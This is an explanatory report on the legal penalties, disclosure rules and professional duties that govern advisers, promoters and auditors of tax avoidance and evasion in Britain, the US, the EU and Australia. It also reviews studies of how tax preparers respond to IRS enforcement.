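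Under the Act, decision-makers must consider whether the result fits the principles and policy of the tax rules, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement exploits a shortcoming in the rules. One sign of abuse is a loss for tax purposes that is significantly greater than the economic loss, provided it is reasonable to assume that Parliament did not anticipate it. The $80 loss fits this description well. HMRC's earlier acceptance of a practice is a sign that the arrangement is not abusive. HMRC cannot charge a penalty until an advisory panel has given an opinion on the arrangement or an equivalent one.

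Most enablers are liable only if they knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the arrangement was abusive. This condition does not apply to marketers, because HMRC thinks anyone selling these schemes should be well aware of what they are. HMRC's *Identify who is classed as an enabler of tax avoidance* gives examples of people who are not enablers. One is a company lawyer who answers a narrow question with no reason to suspect a tax scheme, and who need not ask further questions. Another is an accountant who only completes the client's return and follows professional standards.

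A barrister who gives a second opinion on a scheme is also safe from penalties. One who suggests a change that improves the tax result becomes a designer, unless the advice as a whole recommends against the change. Mentioning a 51% chance of challenge does not count as recommending against it, but warning that HMRC's chance of defeating the scheme is well above 50% could. Under these rules, a clear enough warning can therefore protect an adviser as refusing the work would.

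### Powers added in 2026

The *Finance Act 2026* bans people from promoting marketed arrangements that have no realistic prospect of success, and HMRC can ban the promotion of other arrangements by regulation. According to FCSA, a trade body for companies that employ or pay contractors, the penalty is up to £1 million plus £5,000 for each participant, and HMRC must give the promoter 30 days to respond before imposing it. The promoter and some of the individuals in charge can also be prosecuted.

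ICAEW's *Finance (No. 2) Bill 2025-26 Clauses 156* (2026), a briefing written while Parliament was debating the ban, supported action against the 20 to 30 known promoters. But it warned that, on a strict reading, an honest mistake by any of Britain's 85,000 tax advice firms could become a crime. An adviser can overlook an anti-avoidance rule, and it is hard to prove that advice was not "likely to be" marketed. In Hansard's *Finance (No. 2) Bill (Sixth sitting)* (2026), the record of the committee debate, a minister replied that the measures were not aimed at advisers who make a genuine mistake in good faith. That is some reassurance, but advisers would still be relying on HMRC's restraint.

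Before the Act, HMRC could already order a particular promoter to stop selling a scheme. *Tribunal upholds £1m penalty for breach of a stop notice* (Singh, 2026) describes a company that lost its appeal against a £1 million penalty for ignoring such an order. But many promoters operate from abroad, where British penalties are hard to collect.

Once a promoter has breached the ban or a stop notice, HMRC can send a business a promoter action notice, telling it to stop supplying goods or services that the promoter uses to sell tax avoidance. HMRC expects to send these notices mainly to financial institutions, insurers and social media companies (*Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes*, 2025). They cannot stop anyone providing legal services, audits or internet access. A business that ignores a notice risks a penalty of £1,000 a day. It can appeal on the ground that it does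 not supply the promoter or that its services have nothing to do with the scheme. Opposition members complained that it cannot dispute HMRC's finding about the promoter.

The Act also replaces an older regime for dishonest tax agents. Tax Adviser's *Sanctionable conduct* (2026) explains that, from 1 April 2026, HMRC can penalise an adviser who acts, or fails to act, intending to cause a loss of tax. The first penalty starts at 70% of the tax at stake, up to £1 million, and falls if the adviser admits the conduct. For a repeat offender it can reach 100% with no maximum. HMRC must normally publish the adviser's name if the penalty is more than £7,500. Carelessness does not trigger a penalty, and neither does taking a credible view of the law that HMRC disputes. The regime does not cover people who advise for free, which the article describes as odd if the aim is to deter abuse.

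A 2017 law makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent its staff or agents from helping someone evade tax. Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as a strict liability offence, with reasonable prevention procedures as the only defence. A convicted company faces an unlimited fine, according to Spencer West's *Failure to Prevent the Facilitation of Tax Evasion* (2025). The first prosecution, of the accountancy firm Bennett Verby, began in August 2025, and White & Case's *The paper tiger finally roars* gives a provisional trial date of September 2027. Because the offence concerns evasion, an honestly reported artificial loss would not normally trigger it.

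### Registration of British advisers

Britain had never had a single register of tax advisers. On 18 May 2026 HMRC began requiring anyone clients pay to deal with it on their behalf to register. Sending a return, phoning and messaging through an app all count. Filing through another company's software does too, according to HMRC's *Fact sheet* (2026). Volunteers do not need to register.

HMRC's *Newsletter* (2026) says the requirement to register will reach different groups of advisers in stages until April 2027, and each group has three months to apply. The first group had until 18 August, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Registration is free, but advisers must first register for anti-money-laundering supervision. An adviser who keeps contacting HMRC after being told to stop can be fined or banned. HMRC can also suspend the registration of an adviser it has penalised for promoting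 avoidance. A professional body's briefing on the UK Parliament website warned that this could effectively force a firm to close.

HMRC states that registration does not show that an adviser is competent. The register controls access to HMRC, so someone who designs schemes but leaves all contact with HMRC to others may never have to join it.

### The European Union and Australia

The EU's disclosure rules, known as DAC6, cover cross-border tax arrangements. "Intermediaries", who include designers, marketers and people who knowingly help, must normally report an arrangement to their national tax authority within 30 days of making it available or of the first step in implementing it. National authorities then share the reports with each other.

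DAC6 also uses hallmarks. Some are general, such as a confidentiality clause, a fee that depends on the tax saved, or standardised documents. Others describe a technique, such as buying a loss-making company to use its losses, or moving money in a circle. Both kinds count only if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits. That test does not apply to hallmarks for arrangements that hide who owns an asset or get round the automatic exchange of bank account information. Each member state sets its own penalties. The European Commission has been reviewing the directive as part of a wider effort to simplify EU tax reporting.

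DAC6 would not cover a purely domestic loss scheme. The $80 loss involves a foreign owner, so an equivalent scheme with a taxpayer in an EU country could be reportable.

Australia strengthened its promoter penalties after a scandal at the accounting firm PwC. A partner who had advised the government in confidence on new rules for multinational companies passed the government's plans to colleagues, who used them to attract clients. In 2024 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for a company that promotes a "tax exploitation scheme" from A$7.8 million to more than A$780 million. A court can now impose the greatest of a fixed sum, three times the benefit the promoter received, and 10% of its annual turnover, up to that maximum. The tax office also has six years to bring a case, up from four.

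Under Australian law, a promoter is someone who markets a scheme or encourages interest in it, benefits from doing so and plays a substantial part in the promotion. The scheme's main purpose must be a tax benefit that is not "reasonably arguable". A tax benefit is reasonably arguable if the claim to it is about as likely to be right as wrong. A scheme with a 40% chance of being upheld would therefore count, although in the United States that chance is roughly enough to meet the standard for an ordinary tax position.

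### One marketed loss under two systems

Suppose a promoter sells an artificial capital loss to 20 individuals. Each pays a fee of $25,000, claims a loss of $500,000 and saves $100,000 in tax. The promoter earns $500,000 in all. A separate accountant charges each client $2,000 to prepare the return.

If the IRS has listed the scheme, the American promoter becomes a material advisor once it has told the first client that the loss is deductible, that client has entered the scheme, and the fee is due. If that happens on 10 February, the promoter must file a disclosure with the IRS by 30 April. It must also keep a list of all 20 clients, who disclose the scheme on their own returns. The accountant must meet the standard for tax shelters, which requires a reasonable belief that the deduction would more likely than not be upheld.

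A promoter may have no duty to disclose a scheme that the IRS has not listed. A $500,000 loss is well below the loss threshold for individuals, so the promoter can avoid disclosure by leaving out secrecy clauses and refund promises.

In Britain, the same scheme, with the same figures in pounds, would probably fit the hallmark for loss schemes whether or not HMRC had heard of it. The promoter would have to disclose it within five days of making it available, so HMRC should hear about it before most of the clients sign up.

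Disclosing the arrangement would not make it legal to sell. British law already disallows capital losses from arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose, and HMRC could well argue that this one has no realistic prospect of success. The promoter would then be breaking the new ban even if it had filed every form on time.

The table shows the main penalties each party risks for each kind of conduct if the scheme fails. Some of them could not be charged together.

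| Party | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter, for selling the scheme | $250,000 if it knew or had reason to know its claims were false | Up to £1.1 million under the ban, or £500,000 as an enabler |
| Promoter, for not disclosing it | $250,000, or $375,000 if intentional | A DOTAS penalty |
| Accountant who only prepares returns | $1,000 a return, or $5,000 if wilful or reckless | Nothing as an enabler, but from £70,000 a client if the accountant intended a loss of tax |
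| Each client | $20,000 if disclosed; otherwise $30,000 plus $75,000 for not disclosing | £60,000 if HMRC defeats the scheme under its general anti-abuse rule |

American clients could pay more if a court found that the scheme lacked economic substance. The penalty would be 40% of the underpaid tax if the return did not disclose the relevant facts, and reasonable cause would not be a defence.

If a client devised the loss alone, the disclosure rules in both countries would give the authorities much less information. In the United States, no promoter would file a disclosure or keep a list of clients, though the client would still have to disclose a listed transaction. In Britain, the loss hallmark depends on a promoter expecting several people to use the scheme, so a scheme that one person devised for their own use would probably fall outside it.

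### Fault, fees and paid work

These regimes require very different degrees of fault. HMRC can penalise sanctionable conduct only if it proves intention, and the IRS must prove actual knowledge under section 6701. Section 6694 and most of the enablers' rules also cover people who should have known. The duty to disclose is stricter still, since section 6707 has no general defence of reasonable cause. Lawmakers seem more willing to punish advisers without proof of fault for failing to file a form than for giving bad advice, perhaps because advisers can tell much more easily whether a form is due than how a court will rule.

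Many of the penalties are based on the adviser's fee, which makes them simple to calculate but often too low to deter. The British penalty for enablers equals the whole fee, so it deters an adviser who keeps 60% of the fee as profit only if the chance of paying it is above 60%. One of the Australian measures is three times the fee, which would deter the same adviser if the chance were above 20%. The 50% rate in section 6694 would leave this adviser with a small profit even if detection were certain. Losing a licence may matter more than the fine.

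A fee-based penalty also depends on somebody having paid for help with a particular scheme. Under American law, a return preparer is someone who prepares returns for compensation, and British law generally counts people as enablers only if they act in the course of a business. The British penalty is based only on what the enabler received for its part in the arrangement. If a company charged £20 a month for answers to any question, and one subscriber used the service to design the £100,000 tax saving, the penalty under these rules would be a fraction of that month's £20.

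Parliament set different rules for banks and social media companies, which serve promoters along with millions of other people. The penalty under a promoter action notice is a fixed daily amount, whatever the company earned from the promoter. The company does not have to judge the scheme itself, because its duty to stop begins only after HMRC has identified the promoter.

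## When auditors, lawyers and accountants must refuse, resign or report

The penalties and disclosure forms in tax law deal with particular schemes. Auditors, accountants and lawyers also follow professional rules about what to do when any client has broken the law or is about to. Under most of these rules, a professional who notices a problem raises it with the client, then refuses to take part, resigns if the client persists and, in some cases, tells an outsider. The professions differ most on this last step.

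Many of the rules apply only to a known or suspected breach of the law, so they cover the owner who leaves $10,000 in cash off a return much more clearly than the one who openly claims the $80 loss.

### Noticing the problem

Only auditors have a general duty to look for misconduct. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) requires every audit of a US public company to include procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts.

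Auditors in many other countries follow ISA 250, the international auditing standard on clients' breaches of law. For laws that directly determine figures in the accounts, such as tax and pension law, the auditor must gather evidence that the company has complied. For most other laws, such as environmental rules, the auditor usually only has to question managers and read the company's correspondence with regulators.

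An artificial loss is harder to classify, because a company that claims it openly may not have broken any law. Auditors mostly treat it as a doubtful number. US accounting rules let a company record the tax benefit only if it would more likely than not survive an examination by a tax authority that knew all the facts. Companies with audited accounts and at least $10 million in assets must also tell the IRS about tax positions for which they have recorded a reserve. An auditor who insists on a reserve can therefore bring a doubtful position to the IRS's attention without accusing anyone of a crime.

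American regulators have disagreed about how hard auditors should look for legal breaches. In 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, proposed making them look for a wider range of breaches. Audit firms criticised the plan, and the board dropped it from its 2024 agenda (Ho, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*, 2024). The board's new leaders then dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects they had inherited (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026). In June 2026 they asked the public whether to revive the 2023 proposal (Ho, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, 2026).

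Lawyers, and accountants who are not auditing, mainly have to respond to what they come across. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that professional bodies around the world adopt or adapt. Under the current edition, IESBA (2025), an accountant needs to know only as much law as the work requires, and a court ultimately decides whether a client has broken the law. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules that bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them. In 2023 the ABA added a duty to assess the facts of each matter before accepting it and while working on it.

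### Raising it with the client

Professionals normally have to speak to the client first. Under Circular 230, an adviser who learns that a client left income off a return must promptly tell the client about the omission and its consequences. The client then decides whether to correct the return, and the rule does not require the adviser to tell the IRS.

When the client is a company, the rules also cover whom to approach, since the person who hired the professional may be responsible for the misconduct. The IESBA code suggests talking to someone at least one level above the people involved, and requires the accountant to go to the board, or whoever oversees management, if managers seem to be involved. The accountant must advise the people they approach to correct the misconduct, to prevent it if it has not happened yet, and to disclose it to the authorities where the law or the public interest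 requires.

Section 10A requires an auditor who finds a likely illegal act to tell management and make sure the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, knows about it. The duty applies even if the act is too small to affect the accounts, unless it is clearly inconsequential.

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, an organisation's lawyer represents the organisation itself, not the executives who instruct the lawyer. A lawyer who knows that an employee is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the organisation substantial injury must normally report the matter to someone more senior, and if necessary to the board.

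The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its "up-the-ladder" rule, Part 205, in 2003 after the Enron scandal. A lawyer who represents a public company before the SEC and sees evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer. If the officer does not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee or the board. A "material violation" means a breach of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or something similar. An aggressive tax position would not qualify by itself, though hiding the resulting tax bill from investors might.

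### Refusing to take part

ABA Model Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to advise or help a client to do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may still explain the legal consequences of any plan and help the client make a good-faith effort to find out what the law means. Under a comment on the rule, a lawyer must not take part in a transaction meant to avoid tax by crime or fraud.

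Under Rule 1.2(d), a lawyer can tell the owner with the hidden cash what the penalty for evasion is, but cannot suggest a way to keep it hidden. The $80 loss is less clear, because a lawyer who thinks the scheme would probably fail in court does not necessarily know that it is fraudulent. The rule alone would let lawyers help with much abusive avoidance, and the limits on such help come mostly from Circular 230 and the penalties in tax law.

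IESBA addressed this gap for accountants with the tax planning standards it issued in 2024. When they took effect in July 2025, IESBA (2025) noted that other tax practitioners could follow them too. Their main requirement is that an accountant may recommend or advise on an arrangement only after determining that it has "a credible basis in laws and regulations". IESBA does not set a percentage for this test, and it expects the answer to vary between countries.

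To decide, the accountant might examine the economic purpose of the arrangement, check the assumptions, read the legislation and past court decisions, and find out whether the tax authority has accepted the practice before. Another suggested check is how likely the authority would be to accept the arrangement if it knew all the relevant facts. It would then be unlikely to accept the $80 loss, because the owner never suffered it.

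An accountant who finds no credible basis may still explain why, propose a lawful alternative, or help fix an arrangement the client already has. So an owner who asks about the $80 loss can get a useful answer even if the accountant will not help set it up.

An accountant who finds a credible basis for a tax plan must also consider how the plan could affect the client's reputation and business, and its wider economic consequences, such as the effect on a country's tax revenue. After weighing these, the accountant may decline to recommend a plan that passes the legal test, and must then explain why to the client. If the law is uncertain, the accountant must discuss the uncertainty with the client. The standards do not cover ordinary tax return preparation, but they do cover carrying out a tax plan that someone else designed.

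British accountancy and tax bodies go further in their shared rules, *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation*. Members must not create, encourage or promote arrangements that aim for results contrary to Parliament's clear intention, or that are highly artificial and seek to exploit shortcomings in the law. Because the test depends on Parliament's intention as well as the odds in court, a member might have to refuse a scheme with a respectable chance of winning.

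### Resigning

A client whose adviser or auditor resigns can hire a replacement, who may know nothing about the problem. According to IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), the present rules were written after scandals at companies such as Enron, partly because auditors who suspected a breach had simply resigned. Other concerns were that the duty of confidentiality delayed reports to the authorities and that the old code gave little guidance.

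The IESBA code now states that withdrawing is not a substitute for other action the accountant may need to take. If the proposed new auditor asks, an auditor who withdraws must also provide the relevant facts about the suspected breach, even if the client refuses permission, unless the law forbids it. This makes it harder for a client to hide a suspected breach by changing auditors.

Lawyers must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the professional rules. Since 2023 the Model Rules have specifically required withdrawal when a client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has discussed the limits on what help the lawyer can give. The lawyer normally leaves quietly, but under a comment on Rule 1.2 the lawyer may have to announce the withdrawal and disown an earlier opinion or document that others are still relying on. Lawyers call this a "noisy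 withdrawal", because it warns outsiders that something is wrong without telling them what.

In November 2002 the SEC proposed making noisy withdrawal compulsory. An outside lawyer would have had to resign if the company gave no proper response about a continuing violation likely to cause substantial financial injury. The lawyer would also have had to tell the SEC within one business day that the resignation was for "professional considerations", and to disown any SEC filing the lawyer had prepared and now believed might be misleading.

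Many lawyers objected that this would turn them into informants against their clients. The SEC left the proposal out when it adopted Part 205 in January 2003, and offered an alternative in which the company, not the lawyer, would announce the resignation. It never adopted either version. Part 205 does permit a lawyer to reveal confidential information to the SEC in some cases, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or its investors.

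### Telling an outsider

Section 10A is a rare example of a strict reporting duty, but it applies only after several steps. The illegal act must have a material effect on the accounts, senior managers and the board must have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that failure must be serious enough to justify a non-standard audit report or a resignation. The auditor must then report these conclusions directly to the board.

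If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday, whether or not it resigns.

The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what the report contains, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send it. The company gets the first chance to come forward, so the threat of a report can lead it to do so even if the auditor never sends one.

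IESBA considered a general duty to report, but its final code, in force since July 2017, permits disclosure without requiring it. An early summary in IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* records the view that accountants should have to disclose outside the client when the public interest calls for it and local law allows. Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, also wanted accountants to make sure, where possible, that a suitable authority was told of a breach.

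When deciding whether to disclose, the accountant must weigh how much harm the breach could do, whether any authority can act on the information, and whether the law protects people who report. The IESBA code gives five examples of when disclosure might be right, including bribery, products that endanger public health, and a client that promotes a scheme to help its own customers evade tax. The tax example concerns evasion, so an accountant whose client openly sells artificial losses would have a weaker case for disclosure.

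The American Institute of CPAs adopted a narrower version of these rules. Its members need the client's consent before reporting to an authority, unless the law requires the report. Accountants in the same international network may therefore be freer to report in some countries than in others.

The rules for American lawyers draw similar distinctions. Model Rule 1.6 starts from a duty to keep everything about a client's case secret. Since 2003 it has allowed a lawyer to reveal enough to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause someone else substantial financial injury, if the client is using or has used the lawyer's services to commit it. This exception does not cover a fraud the lawyer merely hears about. Rule 1.13 separately allows a lawyer to reveal information when a company's board refuses to stop a clear violation of the law that would seriously harm the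 company.

New Jersey goes further and requires its lawyers to reveal the information needed to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is likely to cause substantial financial injury. California's confidentiality rules have no exception for financial fraud, so a lawyer there could have to keep the same information secret.

### Suspicious activity reports

Professionals usually raise a suspicion with the client before reporting it, but anti-money-laundering law may require them to report without doing so. In the United States the duty covers banks, securities brokers, casinos, money transmitters and some other financial businesses. A bank must generally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days if it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds. It must not tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report, and the law protects it from civil liability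 for filing.

American lawyers, accountants and tax return preparers have no such duty merely because of their profession. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that included the ENABLERS Act, which would have extended anti-money-laundering duties to some of them. The Senate left the act out of the final law.

In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires accountants and tax advisers, as well as lawyers who handle certain transactions, to report when they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone is laundering money. Laundering includes keeping the proceeds of one's own crime, so the duty covers a client who deliberately hides income and keeps the unpaid tax. The adviser usually reports to a designated person in the firm, who decides whether to pass the report on to the National Crime Agency. Failing to report can bring up to five years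 in prison.

If the owner forgot the $10,000, that is a mistake and not a crime, and the accountant should explain it and help correct the return. If the owner refuses to correct it, the omission starts to look like evasion and the accountant may have to report it. Abusive tax avoidance without concealment or dishonesty would not normally require a report, however weak the legal argument for it.

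A British adviser who tells a client about a report can commit the offence of "tipping off", which carries up to two years in prison. Parliament made an exception for professional advisers who are trying to dissuade a client from committing an offence. Without it, an accountant who suspected evasion might be afraid to tell the client to stop.

These duties can conflict with the accountants' code, which asks an accountant to consider telling the client before going to an authority. In *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026), a reply to IESBA's review of its rules, the international audit network RSM asked for a clear statement that local law prevails where it bars a step in the code. Small firms could otherwise break the law by following the code. RSM also warned that weak whistleblower protection in some countries makes accountants less willing to report.

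### The argument for confidentiality

The usual defence of professional secrecy is that it leads people to obey the law. A client who can speak freely will describe a doubtful plan, the adviser will explain why it is unlawful, and the client will usually drop it. If the client expects the adviser to tell the authorities, the adviser may never hear about the plan. The ABA makes this argument in its comments on Rule 1.6, adding that lawyers know from experience that almost all clients follow their advice.

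A duty of confidentiality stops a lawyer from volunteering what a client said, while legal privilege stops a court or tax authority from forcing the lawyer or the client to reveal legal advice. Privilege has limits; for example, American courts do not protect conversations in which a client sought a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

Suppose 100 clients are each considering something unlawful, and that under strict confidentiality 80 of them tell their advisers, who persuade 60 to stop. Suppose instead that advisers must report anyone who persists, and only 64 clients speak openly. If advisers persuade the same three-quarters, 48 clients stop and the advisers report the other 16. If the authorities stop all 16, advisers and authorities together prevent 64 offences, four more than under confidentiality. If the authorities act on only half of the reports, the total is 56, four fewer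 than under confidentiality.

With these numbers, a reporting duty does more good only if more than 60 clients still confide in their lawyers and the authorities act on most of the reports. The threat of a report might also persuade more clients to stop, which would strengthen the case for reporting. The ABA's claim about experience doesn't settle the matter, because lawyers see the clients who confide in them and take their advice but have little way of knowing how many would have stayed silent under another rule. Evidence on what reporting duties achieve in practice is mixed.

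The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked legal privilege in the 1820s, arguing that an innocent client has nothing to fear from disclosure and a guilty one has no right to help in hiding the truth. His argument works quite well for a promoter who knows that a scheme is a sham, but badly for much of tax, where clients often ask because they do not know whether a plan is lawful. An owner who has read about the $80 loss online and wants to know if it is real has done nothing wrong, but might not ask if the question could lead to an investigation.

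One profession's secrecy can also make it harder for another to carry out its duty to look for misconduct. RSM reported that when a client is under investigation, the client's lawyers may withhold information the auditor needs to judge the effect on the accounts.

American law protects confidentiality more in some professions than in others. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to shield an auditor's tax working papers from the IRS, because an auditor is a "public watchdog" who has a duty to investors as well as to the client. In 1998 Congress gave accountants and other authorised tax practitioners a limited version of the lawyers' privilege. It does not apply in criminal cases or to written communications that promote tax shelters.

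### How the EU court protected lawyers

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered the same question in two cases about DAC6, the EU's disclosure rules. DAC6 lets member states exempt advisers when reporting would breach legal privilege. But a lawyer who used the exemption had to tell any other intermediary involved, such as a bank or accountant, that the duty to report now fell on them.

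On 8 December 2022, in case C-694/20, the Court held that this notice interfered with the client's right to confidential legal advice, according to Chambers' *CJEU affords protection to the doctrine of legal professional privilege*. The notice revealed no details of the advice, but it told the other intermediaries that the client had consulted the lawyer. Simmons & Simmons' *Legality of DAC6* explains that the Court considered revealing the relationship a breach in itself. The Court also found the notice unnecessary because the other intermediaries already had their own duty to report.

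The ruling changed whom lawyers must notify when they claim privilege, but not whether an arrangement must be reported. Suppose a lawyer, an accountant and a bank help a French company buy a loss-making business abroad, and the arrangement is reportable. Before the ruling, the lawyer could claim privilege but had to alert the accountant and the bank. Now the lawyer has to tell only the client. The accountant and the bank must still report the arrangement, and if no one else is available to report it, the client must.

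Organisations of lawyers and tax consultants had also challenged the wider rules in the Belgian courts, partly because they thought the definitions too vague and the reporting duty too intrusive. In case C-623/22, on 29 July 2024, the Court upheld the directive. PwC's *Combating aggressive tax planning* reports that the Court found the duty's interference with people's freedom to organise their private lives justified and proportionate, both for advisers without privilege and for taxpayers who must do the reporting themselves.

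The Court also refused to extend its 2022 ruling to other professions. Some EU countries allow non-lawyers, such as university professors, to represent clients in court, but according to Loyens & Loeff's *Protected tax advice*, they must still notify the other intermediaries. The Court justified treating lawyers differently by their special position in the justice system, which every member state recognises.

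This reasoning can be criticised if the only purpose of secrecy is to encourage candour, because a client who asks an accountant whether an arrangement is lawful needs an honest answer as much as one who asks a lawyer. But the Court was also protecting access to legal advice and representation, and on that basis it makes sense to treat lawyers differently.

### Two requests, three professionals

The table applies these rules to the owner with $10,000 in hidden cash and the owner who wants to claim the $80 loss. It assumes that both owners insist on going ahead and that the British cases have equivalent facts.

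| Professional | Hidden cash | $80 loss, claimed openly |
|---|---|---|
| US lawyer | Must not help, and in most states must keep the secret | May explain the law, but must not assist if the scheme is known to be fraudulent |
| US accountant preparing the return | Must point out the omission and not knowingly sign a false return; no duty to tell the IRS | Risks a penalty unless the loss would more likely than not be upheld |
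| British accountant | Must not help, and must normally report suspected evasion | Must not create, encourage or promote it; must disclose it under DOTAS if acting as a promoter and it fits a hallmark |

All three must refuse to help hide the cash, but only the British accountant must normally report the owner. The rules also limit how each may help with the $80 loss, though the thresholds differ. None must report the owner to the authorities just for asking about the loss.

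## Whether penalties and inspections make advisers and auditors refuse

Professional rules tell accountants to turn down a business owner who insists on hiding $10,000 in cash, and penalties make it risky not to. Refusals are hard to observe because they usually leave no record, so researchers instead study later outcomes, such as errors on tax returns, the amount of tax people pay, or how much investors trust a company's accounts.

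A penalty may seem to have no effect because it is small compared with the fee, because the authorities hardly ever impose it, or because clients whom one adviser refuses go to another. The remedy depends on the cause: raising a fine does little if the authorities hardly ever impose it, and more inspections won't help much if clients can quickly find a less strict adviser.

### Clear rules and unclear ones

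Klepper, Mazur and Nagin (1991), in *Expert Intermediaries and Legal Compliance*, found that American tax preparers discourage clients from breaking clear rules but help them exploit ambiguous ones. A preparer who followed this pattern would tell the owner to report the cash but might help with the $80 loss. The finding is 35 years old and does not come from an experiment. People who have complicated affairs and like taking risks may be more likely to hire an expert, so some of the preparers' apparent influence may reflect their clients' own choices.

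Studies of penalties from the same period had mixed results. Reckers, Sanders and Wyndelts found in 1991 that preparer penalties made certified public accountants less aggressive about the returns they would sign. Cuccia found in 1994 that penalties made accountants put in more effort but did not make their positions less aggressive.

In *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2020) studied how clients and accountants find each other in Italy. They combined the tax records of every sole proprietor in the country over seven fiscal years with the tax agency's audit files. Using quasi-random variation in whom the agency audited, they found that a taxpayer's evasion is correlated with evasion by the same accountant's other clients.

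Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues give two reasons, which they derived from an economic model in *Tax Professionals*, an earlier version of the paper. Taxpayers choose accountants whose tolerance for evasion suits them, and accountants spread information among their clients. For example, an accountant who has just helped one client through an audit can tell the others what the inspectors looked for.

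The first reason counts against a duty to refuse, since it suggests that clients seek out tolerant accountants. But the study did not test a penalty on accountants, so it does not show that a penalty would fail.

Sorting can also help the authorities by concentrating evaders among fewer accountants. Suppose 100 accountants have 50 clients each, and 500 of the 5,000 clients evade tax. If the evaders are spread evenly, an inspector who examines one accountant's clients finds five. If half of the evaders use the same ten tolerant accountants, an inspector who examines the clients of one of those ten finds 25 on average.

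### Letters and visits from the IRS

The best evidence on how preparers respond to the tax authority comes from randomised trials. Masken, in *IRS Preparer-Level Treatment Tests*, describes trials before the 2013 and 2014 filing seasons with people who prepared returns for the self-employed. The IRS selected preparers if a statistical model, built from random audits, flagged more than half of these returns as probably containing errors.

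The IRS then sent revenue agents to some of the preparers to discuss the errors. Others got a letter that reminded them of their duties and warned that they and their clients might be audited. A control group got nothing. The IRS planned for about 1,250 preparers in each group and counted a preparer as a success if the share of flagged returns fell by at least five percentage points.

The success rate among visited preparers was 12 points higher than in their control group in the first year and 13 points higher in the second. So about one in eight visited preparers improved because of the visit. Letters raised the rate by seven or eight points in the first year and by nine in the second, when the IRS sent them only to preparers with a professional credential.

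A visit cost the IRS more than $100 and a letter less than $1. On those figures, the IRS spent over $800 on visits for each extra preparer who improved, compared with less than $15 on letters, and it dropped the visits.

The trials have two main weaknesses. A model flagged the errors and nobody audited the returns, so preparers could have learned to avoid suspicious-looking entries without becoming more accurate. The IRS also excluded preparers it already planned to pursue, such as those under criminal investigation, so the results describe careless or mildly dishonest preparers, not the worst ones.

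Masken also reports on letters that explained new filing requirements for a child tax credit without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Preparers who received them claimed the credit about 4% less often than their control groups. Among preparers with many immigrant clients, the number of children claimed who had an IRS taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number fell by about 10%. Masken counts this as better compliance, but the IRS had not checked whether the missing claims were wrong, and nervous preparers may have turned away families who were entitled to the credit.

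A larger share of later work concerns refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The best known is the earned income tax credit for low-paid workers. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing Voluntary Tax Compliance for Return Preparers* describes a trial by a federal research unit and the IRS. In December 2020 the IRS wrote to 3,555 preparers with many suspect returns whom it had not contacted in the previous three years, and sent no letter to another 890.

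In the control group, 31.9% of returns contained a likely error. The letter reduced this share by 2.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 3.7. For each preparer, it reduced the credits that clients probably claimed in error by about $13,000, or 12%. The Office estimates that the letters saved $129 million in refunds.

The same letter had much less effect on 2,725 preparers whom the IRS had contacted before. Their error rate fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The Office suggests that repeated outreach may lose its effect. Alternatively, the preparers who still made errors after earlier letters may be those who do not respond to letters. A redesigned letter that stressed the consequences of bad returns did no better than the old one.

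Boning, Guyton and colleagues tested visits by IRS revenue officers to employers, not to tax preparers. Visited firms deposited much more tax, and so did other clients of their preparers. In total, the increase from those other clients was 1.2 times the increase from the visited firms. Letters had far less effect. The preparers apparently told clients that the IRS was checking. This shows that advisers can spread deterrence as well as tax tricks, though warning a client is a milder step than refusing one.

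All of these trials concern fairly clear obligations, such as paying over payroll tax or claiming only eligible children. None tests a scheme like the $80 loss, where an adviser who receives a warning letter could answer that the position is arguable. Klepper and colleagues' result suggests that such an adviser would be harder to influence.

### How rarely the IRS acts

The IRS contacts a small share of paid tax preparers, and the share has fallen. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2022), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the number of preparers the IRS selected for each kind of action in its refundable credits programme. The most serious action is a "due diligence visit", in which examiners review 25 to 50 client files and may propose penalties.

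| Action, by fiscal year | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letters to preparers | 17,614 | 17,154 | 7,153 |
| Warning calls to preparers | 2,763 | 2,714 | 801 |
| Warning letters to their clients | 0 | 32 | 1,331 |
| Audits of their clients | 2,928 | 2,712 | 3,015 |
| Educational visits | 201 | 227 | 0 |
| Due diligence visits | 1,050 | 994 | 356 |
| All preparers selected | 24,556 | 23,833 | 12,656 |

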